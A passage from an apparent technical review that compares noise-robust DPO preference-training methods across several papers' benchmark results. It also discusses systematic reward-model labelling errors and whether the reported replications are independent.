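| ROPO, TL;DR win rate | 9.1 | 24.5 | 40% |
| ROPO, HH win rate | 3.6 | 1.2 | 40% |
| FA-DPO, UltraFeedback accuracy | 4.8 | 18.9 | 40% |
| FA-DPO, UltraFeedback win rate | −0.1 | 5.4 | 40% |

Robust DPO follows the expected pattern, although its gains are small. FA-DPO follows it strongly, but its experiment used flips that its own features could predict. Dr. DPO achieves most of its gain without added noise, and on the safety data its gain is slightly smaller with flips than without. Both results would be expected if Dr. DPO helps mainly by making preferences more decisive.

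Natural errors also differ in kind from random flips. Cao and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback prompts without adding noise, and the name of their Llama dataset suggests that a reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the pairs. A reward model gives the same answer each time it scores a pair, so its labels contain no random slips. Its mistakes recur on every similar pair, and no correction for random flips can detect them. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of preference training for image generators, compares a vision-language model's labels with human choices and likewise concludes that the differences were systematic bias rather than random noise. Such errors become part of the preference that the labels appear to show, so a method that has only the labels cannot detect them.

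On these natural labels, the methods rank differently. With Llama, plain DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 40.8%. Robust DPO (37.3%) and Hölder-DPO (39.3%) scored lower, while conservative DPO (41.3%) and RE-PO (44.1%) scored higher. Cao and colleagues also applied ordinary label smoothing to IPO, SimPO and CPO. RE-PO had the highest score in most cases, but label smoothing outscored it in two of the eight comparisons across losses and models, including SimPO on Llama (48.1% against 46.9%). On MultiPref, where the disagreement comes from real people, RE-PO improved on DPO by 3.0 points with Mistral and 4.4 with Llama under the paper's main judge.

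### Comparisons by third parties

Nearly every comparison of these methods comes from researchers who are proposing another one. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), for instance, proposes a method for noise that varies with content and source, and uses conservative and robust DPO as baselines. A neutral benchmark that tunes each weighting separately doesn't seem to exist. The best substitute is to leave out each paper's own method and compare how the older ones rank, since the researchers have no obvious stake in that order. All the figures in the table are win rates except the win-scores from Qu and colleagues, which are averages over three noise levels.

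| Source and test | Added flips | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, TL;DR | 20–40% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Qu and colleagues, HH | 20–40% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| Zhu and colleagues, HH harmlessness | 40%, uniform | 53.4% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, HH harmlessness | 40%, more on close pairs | 53.5% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 58.5% |
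| Fujisawa and colleagues, OASST1 | 40% | 58.0% | – | 57.4% | 60.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | 30% | 41.8% | 42.7% | 43.0% | 52.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | none | 44.2% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 57.4% |
| FA-DPO experiments, UltraFeedback | 40%, by length | 64.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% | – |
| FA-DPO experiments, UltraFeedback | none | 67.0% | 66.7% | 65.6% | – |
| Cao and colleagues, Mistral | none | 28.5% | 29.7% | 28.1% | – |
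| Cao and colleagues, Llama | none | 40.8% | 41.3% | 37.3% | – |

Dr. DPO has the highest score in all seven rows that include it. Four separate groups produced those results with different models and judges, which makes them more convincing than any one paper's claim about its own method. But five of the seven rows used random flips, and none used length-dependent flips, on which Dr. DPO failed in *Learning Where It Matters*.

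Robust DPO beats conservative DPO wherever the table compares them under uniform noise, as the theory predicts. In the last four rows, which cover natural labels and flips that depend on length, it does worse than both conservative and plain DPO, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Robust DPO assumes that labels flip at random at a single rate, and neither case fits that assumption.

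Even these comparisons are not fully independent. *Learning Where It Matters* reports five accuracy figures for Dr. DPO under random flips, and all five match, after rounding, those Wu and colleagues published. Two of its five DPO figures also match. The matching figures may have been copied from Wu and colleagues rather than produced by new runs, in which case they don't count as a replication.

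Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Wu and colleagues found that IPO was on average 3.8% more accurate than DPO in relative terms, and IPO also beat DPO on both models in Cao and colleagues' experiments. But in Qu and colleagues' experiments, which used settings chosen for DPO, IPO won only 10 to 18% of its comparisons with DPO. Any of the other baselines could also have done worse because of its settings.
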